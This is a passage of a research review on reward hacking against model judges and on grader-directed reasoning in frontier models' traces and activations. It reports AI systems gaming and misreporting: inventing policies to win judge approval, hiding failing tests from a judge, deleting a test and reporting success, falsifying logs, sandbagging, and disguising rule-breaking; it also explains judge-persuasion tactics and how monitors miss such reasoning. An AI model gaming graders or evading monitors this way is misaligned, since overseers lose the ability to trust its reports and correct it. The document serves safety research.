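In CHERRL, the researchers know the flaw because they planted it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) looks for flaws that were already there. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with one model judge, then had a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 apply the same rubrics to the same answers. The panel is a stronger reference than the training judge but can still be wrong. Its members agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another.

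Their main measure is the exploitation rate. At checkpoints 25 steps apart, they found the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit, and asked what share of them all three panel members rejected. Let $N_{i,k}$ be 1 if criterion $k$ for prompt $i$ is newly credited, $J_{i,k}$ be 1 if the whole panel rejects it, and $w_{i,k}$ be its weight. Then

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}\,J_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}}$$

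Suppose the judge newly awards the calf answer all ten points, but the panel unanimously rejects the two points for acknowledging uncertainty. The exploitation rate is then 20%. Because a single panel member can prevent a rejection, this measure probably understates exploitation.

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. So by the end, most of the credit the model was newly learning to get was unearned. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the rate did not rise and stayed between 15% and 28%.

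In 36% of 53,447 mistaken judgments, the judge credited an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35% it credited something the answer had left unsaid, and in the rest it accepted a loose match, such as the right topic without the right claim. These proportions hardly changed during training or between judges, which looks more like a model benefiting from a judge's ordinary errors than one inventing new tactics. However, Mahmoud and colleagues analysed the judges' explanations, not any reasoning by the model, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct does not produce a separate reasoning trace.

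A stronger judge did not solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the model trained with the stronger judge to the original model on medical questions. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete, but 2.91 points less concise, 1.10 less relevant and 0.85 less accurate.

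The rubrics seem to have encouraged this. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, and only about 9% to faults it should avoid. As training went on, the answers grew longer and made more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this is a correlation, and that they did not test whether reweighting the rubric would prevent it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) illustrate the same weakness in *Rubric Armor* with a rubric that asks only for the capital of France, and so gives full marks to an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia. They had one model write bad answers that pass a rubric and another repair the rubric. Judges with the repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, up from 70.1%, so the repairs left many flaws.

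Gaming of this kind is especially hard to recognise in a trace. A line such as "I should also cover compression stockings, travel insurance and hydration" sounds conscientious, even if the additions make the advice to see a doctor today easy to miss. Asking whether the plan would still raise the score under an unbiased judge doesn't help, because the judge is applying the rubric correctly. The monitor would have to assess whether the additions improve the answer, which would mean grading the answer itself.

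Mahmoud and colleagues found one warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They showed the model the rubric, sampled its answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were under the model when the rubric was removed. This difference closely tracked the panel's scores during training, and with the weaker judge, both stopped improving at about the same time. Developers can use it to decide when to stop training, but it doesn't show why the model wrote what it wrote.

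### Tactics that persuade judges

Some features of an answer raise its score by influencing the judge's opinion of it. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, added seven kinds of persuasive sentence to incorrect mathematics solutions and asked 14 model judges to score them from 0 to 5. For example, they added claims that an expert had checked the solution, that 93% of people agreed with it, or that the judge had approved similar reasoning before.

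All 14 judges were susceptible. The appeal to the judge's past decisions worked best, raising scores by 3.6% on average in the cases where it raised them at all, while claims of expert approval raised them by 2.5%. Pleading for sympathy often lowered the score. GPT-4o, the most resistant judge, still gave scores up to 4.2% higher. These effects are small and the judges are now old, but reinforcement learning can amplify a small, consistent advantage. The researchers chose the sentences themselves, so the experiment measures only how judges respond to them.

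A confident claim can fool a judge even without a solution behind it. Lyu and colleagues tested an answer that consisted only of "Correct. This can be proven by applying the following theorems". A small judge, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, accepted it on 90% of problems. Newer judges can be much harder to fool this way. Qwen3.8-27B accepted only two of the 14 exploits on any problem, and the more successful one on 1.5% of problems. Unsupported claims also appeared during training in Wong and colleagues' coding experiments, where judges were slightly more likely to miss hacks that printed "All tests passed!"

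Explanations can also persuade judges unintentionally. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) compared ordinary plausible explanations with explanations written to persuade, keeping the image, question and answer fixed. Both shifted the judges' verdicts by similar amounts. A fluent account of muscle strain may therefore lead a judge to accept a mistaken answer about the calf, even if the model wrote it only to explain the answer.

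Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report the most elaborate tactics in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on general requests with a judge that reasoned before scoring. When asked to write about personal habits, the trained model refused, citing a platform policy against writing text. It then wrote an end-of-response marker, added a note praising the refusal as correct, and made up a policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. Liu and colleagues found the same strategy in more than 100 answers they inspected by hand.

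This strategy fooled judges that had not provided the reward. It earned high scores from the much larger gpt-oss-120b, even after the researchers added instructions aimed at the pattern. The model scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard with GPT-4.1 as the judge, ahead of Gemini 2.5.

This would look like a scheme if a person did it, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct writes its answer directly, without a reasoning trace, so the tactic developed without any private written planning. Training may have built it up piece by piece, with each piece raising the score a little. The model could also build on what it had already written in the answer, such as by making up a policy to match its refusal. This gives reason to doubt that elaborate fabrications, like the invented clinical study, will leave a plan in the trace. It also means that a monitor should read the answer, where this particular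 scheme is visible.

### Has anyone coded the reasoning for these tactics?

No published experiment appears to have trained a reasoning model against a flawed judge on open-ended tasks and then counted how often the model's traces mention the judge, a persuasive tactic or a plan to hide a defect. CHERRL came closest, but its monitor gave verdicts on whole checkpoints and had access to the answers.

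Researchers have categorized reasoning on open-ended tasks for other purposes. *R2-Write* (2026) compared reasoning about writing with reasoning about mathematics, and found that planning dominated the writing traces while checking and backtracking were rare. That planning was about the text, and the researchers did not look for tactics aimed at a judge.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) looked for reward hacking in 103 long coding transcripts from Qwen3.5-27B. They split the transcripts into pieces of about a sentence and had another model label the pieces that expressed hacking or a decision not to hack. They also tested writing tasks, where a judge checked whether the reasoning considered an exploit such as flattering the grader. But the writing tasks state the scoring metric in the prompt, so they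 show what a model does when told how it will be scored, not whether it writes down a preference it picked up in training.

### An experiment that would fill the gap

The missing experiment could use CHERRL's two judges and a reasoning model that already mentions graders occasionally. The researchers would train one copy of the model with the clean judge and another with the judge that has a planted bias. They would also train a third copy with the biased judge, but its prompts would describe what the judge scores highly. The third copy's traces should contain many stated plans to game the judge, which would let the researchers measure how well their coders and monitors recognise such plans.

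The judge's biases should take different amounts of planning to exploit. On the calf question, the judge might reward a reassuring last line, unwarranted certainty, or a citation it never checks. If the amount of planning affects how often a model states its plan, stated plans should be more common for invented citations than for the reassuring line.

Both judges would see only the answers, but feedback spillover could still reduce mentions of graders in the traces. The copy trained with the clean judge would help show this, because such mentions would become rarer in its traces too.

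People would then label traces from before and after gaming starts, without seeing the answer, the training step or which copy wrote the trace. They could use the five categories set out earlier, from naming the grader to planning to hide a defect. Around 300 traces per checkpoint would give a 95% chance of including at least one example of a behavior found in 1% of traces. Checkpoints should be close together around the start of gaming. In CHERRL's longer runs, the monitor's 16 sampled steps could be about 40 steps apart, and some habits spread in fewer steps than that.

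The clean copy also lets researchers estimate $v$. Suppose 70% of answers from the biased copy end with the reassuring line, compared with 10% from the clean copy. By the same calculation as in the thyroid experiment, the bias accounts for at least $(0.7 - 0.1)/0.7$, or 86%, of the biased copy's reassuring endings. If coders find a judge-related reason in 3% of the traces for those answers, and miss none, then at most about 3.5% of the gamed answers have such a reason in their trace.

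A further test could help show whether the gaming depends on a plan written in the trace or is a habit. The researchers could take a trace from before the gaming started, have the later model write an answer from it, and see whether the reassuring line still appears. If it does, the later model doesn't need a plan in the trace to produce the line. If it disappears, the gaming depends on something in the newer traces, and the coders can look for what changed. The researchers could also check when mentions of the judge become common in the traces. If this happens before the tactic spreads, the mentions may be part of how the model found it. If they appear only afterwards, they are more likely to be a by-product.

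A well-funded group could afford such an experiment, since all the model training in the CHERRL study took about 2,000 hours on H100 chips. Generalising the result to production models would be harder. Training a small model with a judge that has one artificial bias gives it little incentive to reason about the judge, whereas a frontier model has been trained with many graders and may already have learned strong expectations about what they reward.

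## Grader reasoning observed in the traces of frontier models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both read their own models' traces for signs of such expectations. Nobody planted a flaw in these cases, so nobody knows how much gaming there was to find. But the models are far more capable than those in the controlled experiments, and most of the prompts didn't mention a grader.

### Metagaming during o3's training

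The most detailed study is OpenAI's work on metagaming, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya published in March 2026 and which OpenAI is continuing with Apollo Research, a safety research organisation. They examined checkpoints (saved copies) of o3 from reinforcement learning aimed at improving its capabilities. OpenAI had not yet given the model any safety training, so safety training cannot explain why it wrote about tests. A monitor marked the traces that contained metagaming in alignment evaluations, which give a model an opportunity to deceive someone or break a rule, and in hard engineering problems that OpenAI uses to measure capabilities.

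Metagaming became more common in both groups. On the alignment evaluations, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it might be in a test of alignment also rose, from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no alignment tests. The rate stayed at zero on the engineering problems, so the model was not making the remark indiscriminately. The training apparently made the model more inclined to mention tests, but its ability to tell tests from real use when asked afterwards did not improve significantly.

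Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that the share of traces with metagaming rose steadily on the log-falsification test, while the amount of reasoning per sample and per message stayed about the same. In this test, the model records a value that exceeds a required threshold and can falsify the log to avoid a penalty. They checked the amount of reasoning because longer traces have more room for remarks about graders, which alone could have explained the increase.

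Another test suggests that the remarks depend on the consequences of the score. The prompt tells the model that it is being evaluated and that scoring above a threshold on a set of questions will block its deployment. Over training, the model wrote more about being evaluated, under a wide range of definitions of such remarks. When the researchers reversed the rule, so that scoring below the threshold blocked deployment, they saw no such increase. If the remarks were only a verbal habit, they would probably have increased in both versions.

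The model also reasoned more explicitly about "reward" and more often searched its environment for a grader it assumed was there, but successful reward hacking stayed very rare in this period of training. On some alignment tests the model often misbehaved and metagamed, but the misbehaviour did not consistently rise with the metagaming. Frequent reasoning about graders is therefore weak evidence that a model is gaming them.

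The monitor's standards are hard to assess because the post doesn't include its instructions. When the researchers compared the monitor's labels with those for awareness of alignment tests, they also found a few traces that had the narrower label without the broader one, which should be impossible. They attributed this to grading errors on ambiguous remarks.

### What kind of grader the model imagines

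The published excerpts come from four tests: log falsification, the question set, an impossible software task, and a survey about power. The software task tests whether the model falsely claims success. In the survey, the model submits private answers that will affect what it may do in a later deployment. It then has to give a copy to a safety board, which will refuse the upgrades if the answers seem too power-seeking.

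| Test | What the model wrote about | Grader imagined | Closest category of grader reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible software task | Whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its work and catch its workaround | A program | Planning to hide a defect |
| Survey about power | Whether a "hidden evaluation" would compare its two sets of answers and penalise changes | Unclear | Planning to hide a defect |
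| Same survey, another trace | Which answers would produce the verdict "CORRECT" | Unclear | Inferring what the grader wants, but for the score alone |
| Log falsification | Whether a language model would rate believability, or the scoring would classify the text or look for keywords | A model judge, then a program | Inferring what the grader wants |
| Question set that forbids using code | Whether someone inspecting the conversation would see it run code | An overseer, not a grader | None |

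Only the log-falsification trace clearly refers to a model judge, and it mentions simpler programs almost immediately afterwards. A model might include or avoid certain words if it expects a keyword search, or make a false log sound plausible if it expects a judge of believability. At the late checkpoint, the model misbehaved in 95.2% of samples on this test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't report in how many of those samples it considered a model judge, so the excerpt shows that such reasoning occurs but not how common it is.

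The tasks where the model rarely mentioned oversight are just as relevant to open-ended work. In the LessWrong discussion, one of the post's authors said these included very simple coding problems and single-turn chat questions about AI research, such as a request to propose a new architecture for combining vision, language and audio. That request is much more like medical advice or an essay than the impossible software task is. The author suggested informally that the model thinks about feedback where doing so would have been useful in training on capability tasks. A model trained extensively on judge-scored advice might therefore mention judges in places where this one didn't, or it might learn to please them without needing to think about it.

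The same author described a test with about 100 variants in which the user explicitly permits an action that would otherwise be concerning. The model wrote extensively about grading in only one variant, which asked for a realistic phishing email for a training course. The request could have been misuse or legitimate work, and the model tried to work out which response would pass the test. Ambiguity about the right answer seems to prompt this kind of reasoning, and the right advice about a swollen calf is often ambiguous too.

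### Words that change their meaning

o3 came to use "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for oversight, so a search for "grader" or "judge" would miss these words. Schoen and Nitishinskaya counted, at different checkpoints, how often they and "reward" referred to something outside the task's story. The model rarely used the words early in training. Later it used them more often, and a growing share of the uses referred to oversight or feedback.

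The researchers found candidate words by comparing word frequencies in the traces with those in ordinary web text and looking for extreme outliers. One of the stranger outliers is "Redwood", apparently from Redwood Research. On five of the alignment tests, the model used it more often than "OpenAI", usually in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment. METR, an independent evaluator, had noticed a similar pattern in GPT-5.

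Adding these words to a search list would only partly solve the problem, since each also has an ordinary meaning. A trace about a basketball app, for example, would naturally mention a scoreboard. If a model writes, about the calf question, "the aggregator will want a definite line here", a monitor that reads only that trace may think "aggregator" means part of some software. A monitor that knows how this model uses the word can recognise a reference to a judge. The developer would also have to recheck the meanings after further training.

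### From late training to release

OpenAI compared the late checkpoint with the released o3, which had also been through safety training. The results differed greatly between tests:

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released model | Misbehaviour, late checkpoint | Misbehaviour, released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible software task | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not given | Not given |
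| Log falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Question set with a penalty for high scores | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

Both the misbehaviour and the mentions of graders almost disappeared on log falsification. Schoen and Nitishinskaya offer two explanations. The model may have learned to keep honest logs for the intended reasons, and so not need to think about the scoring. Or it may still think about the scoring but have learned not to write this down. They say they are working on ways to tell these apart.

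The released model is unlikely to have a general habit of silence about graders, because it still metagamed in more than half of samples on the software task and on the question set. But safety training could still have suppressed remarks about the grader in situations similar to those it covered. One of the post's authors has said on LessWrong that o3's safety training included supervised training on the reasoning itself. If the example traces discussed rules and honesty but never a grader, the model could have learned to write that way whatever else affected its answer. The feedback spillover described earlier could also have removed the remarks without any training on the traces. The model's good behaviour doesn't rule out unstated reasoning about the grader, since a model that had correctly guessed what the test rewards would also keep an honest log.

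Metagaming was much rarer in ordinary use. A monitor flagged possible cases, and reviewers checked them. They confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of recent internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the assistant's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. OpenAI warns that the rates are not comparable between models. None of the confirmed traces showed awareness that the model was in deployment. The manual review removed false alarms, which can easily outnumber cases this rare, but it couldn't recover cases that the monitor missed or that the model never wrote down.

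### Worked traces from Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic reported a similar trend in its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8. Researchers sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from much of the model's reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 4.7 summarised them and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour, and researchers reviewed the summaries and related transcripts. Mentions of graders, checkers and hidden tests were more common than the researchers had noticed in earlier models, though they described that comparison as anecdotal.

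In about 0.1% of the sampled episodes, or several hundred transcripts, Anthropic found the model considering how to please a grader by means that didn't fit the task's stated purpose. This criterion is much narrower than metagaming, which includes harmless reasoning, so the rate cannot be compared with OpenAI's. Anthropic's figure may also be too low, because a summary can easily leave out one revealing sentence.

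In some of these traces, the model clearly assumed that its grader was a program. It chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch, or worked out the scoring formula by testing candidate functions against a stated baseline score. In other cases, it used assumptions about the grader to justify an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong. Anthropic doesn't say what kind of grader the model had in mind in those cases.

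The most detailed examples come from early in training, on tasks where the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. The prompts did not say that anyone would grade the work, but the setting may have hinted at it, since the machines often had only one usable application and the instructions could be unusually detailed.

In one task, the user asked the model to schedule a social-media post and keep hashtags out of its text, because a particular hashtag belonged in the signature. The model wondered whether a grader would look for that signature in the stored post. It reread the instruction, decided that this was unlikely, and listed four probable checks: the post should contain a promotional code and a web address, and it should contain neither hashtags in general nor the signature's hashtag. A program could make these checks by searching the text. They also follow from the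 user's request, so the model was reasoning about a grader to understand the task, and its reasoning would hardly change if it had written "the user" instead of "the grader".

A similar remark appears in a trace where the model was writing a query for a web analytics tool. It could identify a goal by name or number, and either would select the same visits. The model considered whether the choice mattered to the grader and chose the name as perhaps "more defensible/readable". A program that compared the results should accept both versions, so the model may have been imagining a human or model judge who would read the query. This too is ordinary inference about a grader, and the tactic is harmless because a readable query is also better for the user.

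The trace about a conflicting clock is harder to classify. The user wanted a lesson to stay hidden until a set date because it was still under legal review, but the computer's clock showed that the date had passed. The model speculated that the grader's environment might have an earlier clock and wrote that it would set the requested date if it could, without asking about the conflict. It was presumably imagining a grader program that inspects the application's settings. Setting the date would follow the instruction literally, but might publish the lesson at once on a machine whose clock was past that date. The reasoning falls between trying to understand the request and following its wording while missing its purpose.

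A stronger sign of gaming came from a check for sandbagging on tests of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview screen 780 transcripts, and a researcher examined the five that scored above a threshold. In one, a version of Opus 4.8 without harmlessness training faced a biology task whose requirements conflicted if read strictly. It favoured the requirement that was easier to check, because failing that one would definitely lose marks, while the grader probably could not verify the other. It is unclear from the trace whether this grader was a program or a model.

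This reasoning fails the test proposed earlier, since the model would lose its stated reason for the choice if the grader could verify both requirements. The model comes close to meeting one criterion while knowing that another part of the task may suffer. Anthropic classified the transcript as an ordinary weighing of tradeoffs, which is also reasonable because the model had to compromise somewhere. On the calf question, a model would be doing the equivalent if it took great care over the warning signs that a judge can compare with a rubric, but little over whether ibuprofen is safe with the woman's tablets.

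The clearest plan to game a judge targeted one that actually existed. During testing before release, someone used Opus 4.8 in a coding tool where a language model acted as judge, reading the latest part of the transcript and telling the agent to keep working if tests were still failing. Opus 4.8 opened the script that produced this message. It decided that some failing tests did not reflect the quality of its solution and that the judge was wrong. It then wrote a plan to keep evidence of the failures from appearing in the text the judge would see, and carried it out.

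The model planned to hide a defect from a model judge and wrote the plan in terms that a monitor could easily recognise. Anthropic describes attempts to bypass model graders as very rare and gives only this one example. The circumstances also favoured a written plan, because the model had a rejection message and a script that showed how the judge worked, and it needed several steps to get around the judge. A model that gives medical advice usually submits one answer and receives no reply from the judge.

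Anthropic called the growing speculation about graders the most concerning trend in Opus 4.8's training, because it may suggest that the model values appearing to succeed over succeeding. But the model made fewer misleading claims about its work than earlier models did, and researchers saw no clear instances of similarly overt reasoning in the final version. The system card includes a review of the draft by Claude Mythos Preview, which objected that no evaluation tested specifically for gaming of the training process and recommended checking that the claim about late training was based on the released checkpoint across the relevant environments. Anthropic agreed that better measurements would be desirable. The same two explanations are possible for why the remarks disappeared as with o3. Anthropic also found signs of unwritten grader reasoning in the model's activations, which the next section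 discusses.

### Claude Opus 5

Anthropic reviewed summaries of about 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of training for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. It again found attempts to satisfy inferred grading criteria instead of doing the requested task, but gave no rate, so it is unclear whether the behaviour was more or less common than in Opus 4.8.

In the clearest concerning pattern, the model stated answers more confidently than its reasoning could support, sometimes after using cues in the problem to guess what the grader expected. In a puzzle about folding a cube, it wrote that B was the "typical answer" and chose B without working out the folds. It then told the user that only one option kept the diagonals consistent. The trace never mentions a judge, and the guess is about an answer key, which a program could apply, but a judge that read the invented explanation might well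 give credit for it. A monitor could catch the mismatch by comparing the reasoning with the answer, but not by looking only for plans to deceive, because the trace contains none.

In a multiple-choice accounting question during internal use, the model did write down its plan. It calculated 3,300, saw that this wasn't an option, and tried to guess the letter in the answer key. It noticed that showing all the figures would expose the inconsistency and decided to omit one. The final answer gave about 3,600 as the result of a calculation the model had not made. The model again imagined the grader as an answer key, but hiding the figure would help only if someone read the working. This closely resembles the invented example in which a model leaves the woman's tablets out of its advice so that the judge won't notice the gap. Anthropic found misleading accounts of at least this severity in less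 than 0.01% of monitored completions.

Some traces did not include the reason for the final answer. When asked how likely a program was to compile, Opus 5 repeatedly settled on 0.85 in its reasoning, then submitted 0.82 without explaining the change. The change may have been trivial, but if a model changed a piece of advice without explanation, a monitor would be just as unable to see why.

Opus 5 also wrote that it might be in a test less often than Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5 did. Anthropic says the cause is unclear. White-box analyses still found awareness of graders that was not written in the chain of thought, so the drop is not simply an improvement.

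### Disagreement over how to read the traces

One critic of the concept of metagaming argues on LessWrong that the boundary between a task's story and its grading exists mainly in the mind of the person who wrote the prompt. Two people might send the same request, one wanting the model to ignore assessment and the other expecting it to consider what an assessor would count as a good result. The model can distinguish between them only by reasoning about the sender's intentions, which already takes it outside the story.

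The critic's main example is a benchmark question that shows the model another test question and asks whether that text is "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior". The o3 checkpoint tried to work out who would ask this and to remember the dataset it came from. The critic also found the wording confusing and looked up the dataset's paper to find the intended answer. The critic reads the trace as a sensible attempt to understand a badly worded question.

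One of the post's authors replied that the example was meant to show how hard it is to classify such reasoning as aligned or misaligned, and conceded that the post should have explained this. The post describes metagaming as broadly useful reasoning. The author also pointed to clearer examples. In one, a model taking a capability test reasoned that it should not cheat because a monitor might be watching, although the task mentioned no monitor. The author accepted that the concept was loose and could be improved.

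The critic is right about many of the milder traces. The reasoning about the social-media post and the analytics query is ordinary attention to requirements, phrased in terms of a grader. But the objection is weaker against a monitor for judge gaming, which needs to decide whether the plan relies on the grader's mistakes, not whether the grader is part of the story. The attempt to hide failing tests from a judge relies on such mistakes, however one interprets the original task.

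Both sides accept that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants, and experiments on the o3 checkpoints, described in a later section, support this. They disagree mainly about how far it extends beyond tasks that look like graded exercises. The critic reports anecdotal evidence that models focused too narrowly on a numerical score from a model judge, but used much better judgment when given the same rubric as a description of what the user wanted. The author replied that reward hacking happens fairly regularly in everyday coding. OpenAI's low rates in ordinary traffic fit the critic's view better, but they count only what the models wrote.

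A separate objection is that some of the text may be too garbled to interpret. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* evaluated 14 models and found that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent answers. Claude models were notably more legible. A critic later repeated the experiment on R1 through a different provider and got much less illegible text and much higher accuracy, so part of the effect may have come from how the original provider ran the model. A commenter on the LessWrong post *the unintelligibility is ours* accepted that the strange language was real but said the published examples were cherry-picked.

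The metagaming author answered that earlier work with o3 had usually paired selected examples with random ones and had counted unusual words across whole sets of traces. Some of these words were more common on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, than on alignment tests. That is good evidence against cherry-picking, but it also means that unusual words may have nothing to do with oversight. The author also distinguished the released o3's long repetitions of words such as "disclaim" and "illusions", which seem to have come almost entirely from safety training, from words like "watchers", which took on new meanings during the earlier capability training. Someone reading the traces has to learn these new meanings but may be able to skip the repetitions.

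Even a readable trace may not show why the model acted as it did. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that the checkpoint's reasoning did not directly reveal why it misbehaved. One of them commented that a trace can fit several mutually exclusive explanations of the model's motive. In some traces from the question set, the model considered whether the test was checking if it was clever enough to underperform, then gave wrong answers to demonstrate cunning. Further tests did not establish that this reasoning caused the wrong answers.

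A LessWrong user tested a simpler explanation for the released o3's sandbagging, that the model misunderstood what its user wanted. Each of two separate changes to the prompt, meant to clarify this, stopped the sandbagging. One marked the section on consequences as something for models to ignore, which o3 might have taken as an instruction not to sandbag. The other replaced that section, which could also have removed o3's reason to sandbag. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that the sandbagging persisted under a wide variety of other changes, and they think the threat to deployment at least partly motivated it.

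## Grader reasoning found in model activations but not in the text

A model that has stopped writing about graders may still represent them internally. Researchers check for this by reading the model's activations, the lists of numbers the network computes at each token. Between April and June 2026, Anthropic published three rounds of such readings for its own models. They rely mainly on a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a tool that turns an activation into a short text description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) explains how the tool works and reports tests of its reliability.

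### How the tool turns activations into text

An NLA consists of two language models, both of which begin as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation, inserted into a fixed prompt where a word would normally go, and writes a description of four or five short snippets. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description and $R(z)$ the reconstruction, training reduces the average squared error:

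$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

The reconstructor learns by adjusting its output towards the true activation. The verbaliser is trained with reinforcement learning, with more reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. The researchers measure success as the share of variance explained, where 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 means it is perfect. Their NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8.

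This objective doesn't require descriptions to be true, or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets and list what a language model would be "thinking about" where each one ended. They trained both halves of the NLA on these lists before the main training, and acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. They also checked whether the two halves were using a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

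The descriptions still contain many errors. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentions. Such mistakes can survive training because a false detail on the right theme may help the reconstructor approximate the activation. The verbaliser is also a complete language model, so it can infer things that the activation doesn't contain. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the input text, general themes were right more often than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. This check doesn't work for claims about what the model was considering.

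Suppose an NLA describes a token in the calf answer as "the judge wants a firm line here". The description's general theme, evaluation, is more trustworthy than its details. But we need the details to tell whether the model is thinking of a judge or a test program, and whether it plans to exploit the judge or merely expects a score.

Two experiments suggest that the descriptions can nevertheless reveal something the model hasn't written. One tested for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as showing awareness if any of their descriptions mentioned a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses showed awareness, and on seven of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic generally lowered the rate, as expected if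 the measure tracks suspicion. But on a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail someone, the NLA detected less awareness than the model's own text showed. The sample mostly missed the few sentences in which the model voiced its suspicion, and even the descriptions of tokens next to those sentences didn't mention it.

In the other experiment, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number, without mentioning the reward. The researchers then edited the descriptions at one token of the formula to refer to a penalty. They passed the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation at that token. Odd answers became much more common, so the edited part of the description corresponded to something the model was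 using. However, the result depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

### Two training transcripts from Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview says unwritten reasoning about graders was rare in training and gives two examples. In one, the task forbade macros, Python and scripts. The model broke the rule about macros, then began its script with the line `No_macro_used=True`, setting a variable the rest of the script didn't need. It wrote nothing about grading, but the NLA described the variable as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". Other NLA descriptions included guesses about what the grader would check, such as the state of the files.

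In the other example, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying one. It then reported that all five tests passed but did not mention the deletion. The descriptions for about 10% of the tokens mentioned a grader, and some described worry about a penalty for deleting tests.

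A monitor that could see the model's actions could flag both cases without activations, because the record shows both the false label and the missing file. The descriptions add a motive, which is the hardest part to verify. In the second example, according to the system prompt, most of the reward came from making the failing tests pass, so some of the descriptions may just reflect the prompt. Anthropic did not test whether the model's representation of a grader affected its behavior.

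Anthropic also looked for confirmation with sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a fixed set of learned features. A feature for knowingly breaking rules was active while the model deleted the tests, but the researchers found no feature for graders. They suspect the feature set was too small, and were inclined to trust the descriptions because they appeared at so many tokens. Repetition is a reasonable sign of reliability, although the evidence for that comes from claims about the input text.

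The grader in the first example sounds like a program that inspects files. Neither example clearly involves a model judge.

### Counting episodes in Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic tried to measure how common this was in Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers sampled tens of thousands of episodes from across the model's reinforcement learning and ran the NLA on 50 random tokens that the model had written in each. A Claude model judged whether each description reflected reasoning about a grader or rubric. The researchers also recorded whether the prompt mentioned grading and whether the model had written about it. Another classifier then judged whether the awareness was exploitative, meaning that the model was adapting its behaviour to game the grader instead of doing what the task intended.

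In about 5% of episodes, the descriptions indicated that the model was aware of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's text had mentioned. This happened on ordinary code, text meant for the user, and unrelated reasoning. Anthropic thinks the true rate could be higher because it sampled so few tokens, but it was not fully confident in its classifiers. The figure is an average over training and may not describe the released model.

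Exploitative awareness appeared in 0.5% of all sampled episodes, though this figure depends somewhat on the wording of the classifier's prompt. Unlike the 5% figure, it includes episodes whose prompts referred to grading, and Anthropic says many of these may be fairly benign. Anthropic does not trust the method to give precise rates for either kind of awareness.

Sampling can push the estimate in both directions. If a share $q$ of an episode's tokens have descriptions that mention a grader, then the chance that 50 random tokens include at least one of them is

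$$1 - (1 - q)^{50}$$

For an episode like the one with the deleted test, where $q$ was about 10%, this probability is over 99%. If $q$ is 1%, it falls to 39%, so the method would miss most such episodes. The formula also applies to false positives. If one flagged token is enough to flag an episode, and the NLA and the classifier together falsely detect a grader at one token in a thousand, about 4.9% of episodes would be flagged by accident, which is almost the whole reported rate. Mistakes probably cluster in certain episodes, which would lower this number, but the calculation shows how accurate the method has to be at each token.

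Reading more tokens would reduce the misses, but an NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so 50 activations already require about 25,000 tokens of description per episode. The method might suit short advice better than long coding sessions. If a 600-token answer about the calf contained one 20-token sentence aimed at the judge, a sample of 50 tokens would include part of it about four times in five.

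In 0.1% of episodes, Opus 4.8's written reasoning showed it trying to please a grader in ways that didn't fit the task. The ratio of this figure to the 0.5%, one fifth, is not an estimate of $v$, the share of gamed answers where the model writes in its trace that it is gaming. The 0.1% comes from reading summaries of whole transcripts and the 0.5% from isolated tokens, and the two reviews defined the behaviour differently. Some episodes may also count towards both figures.

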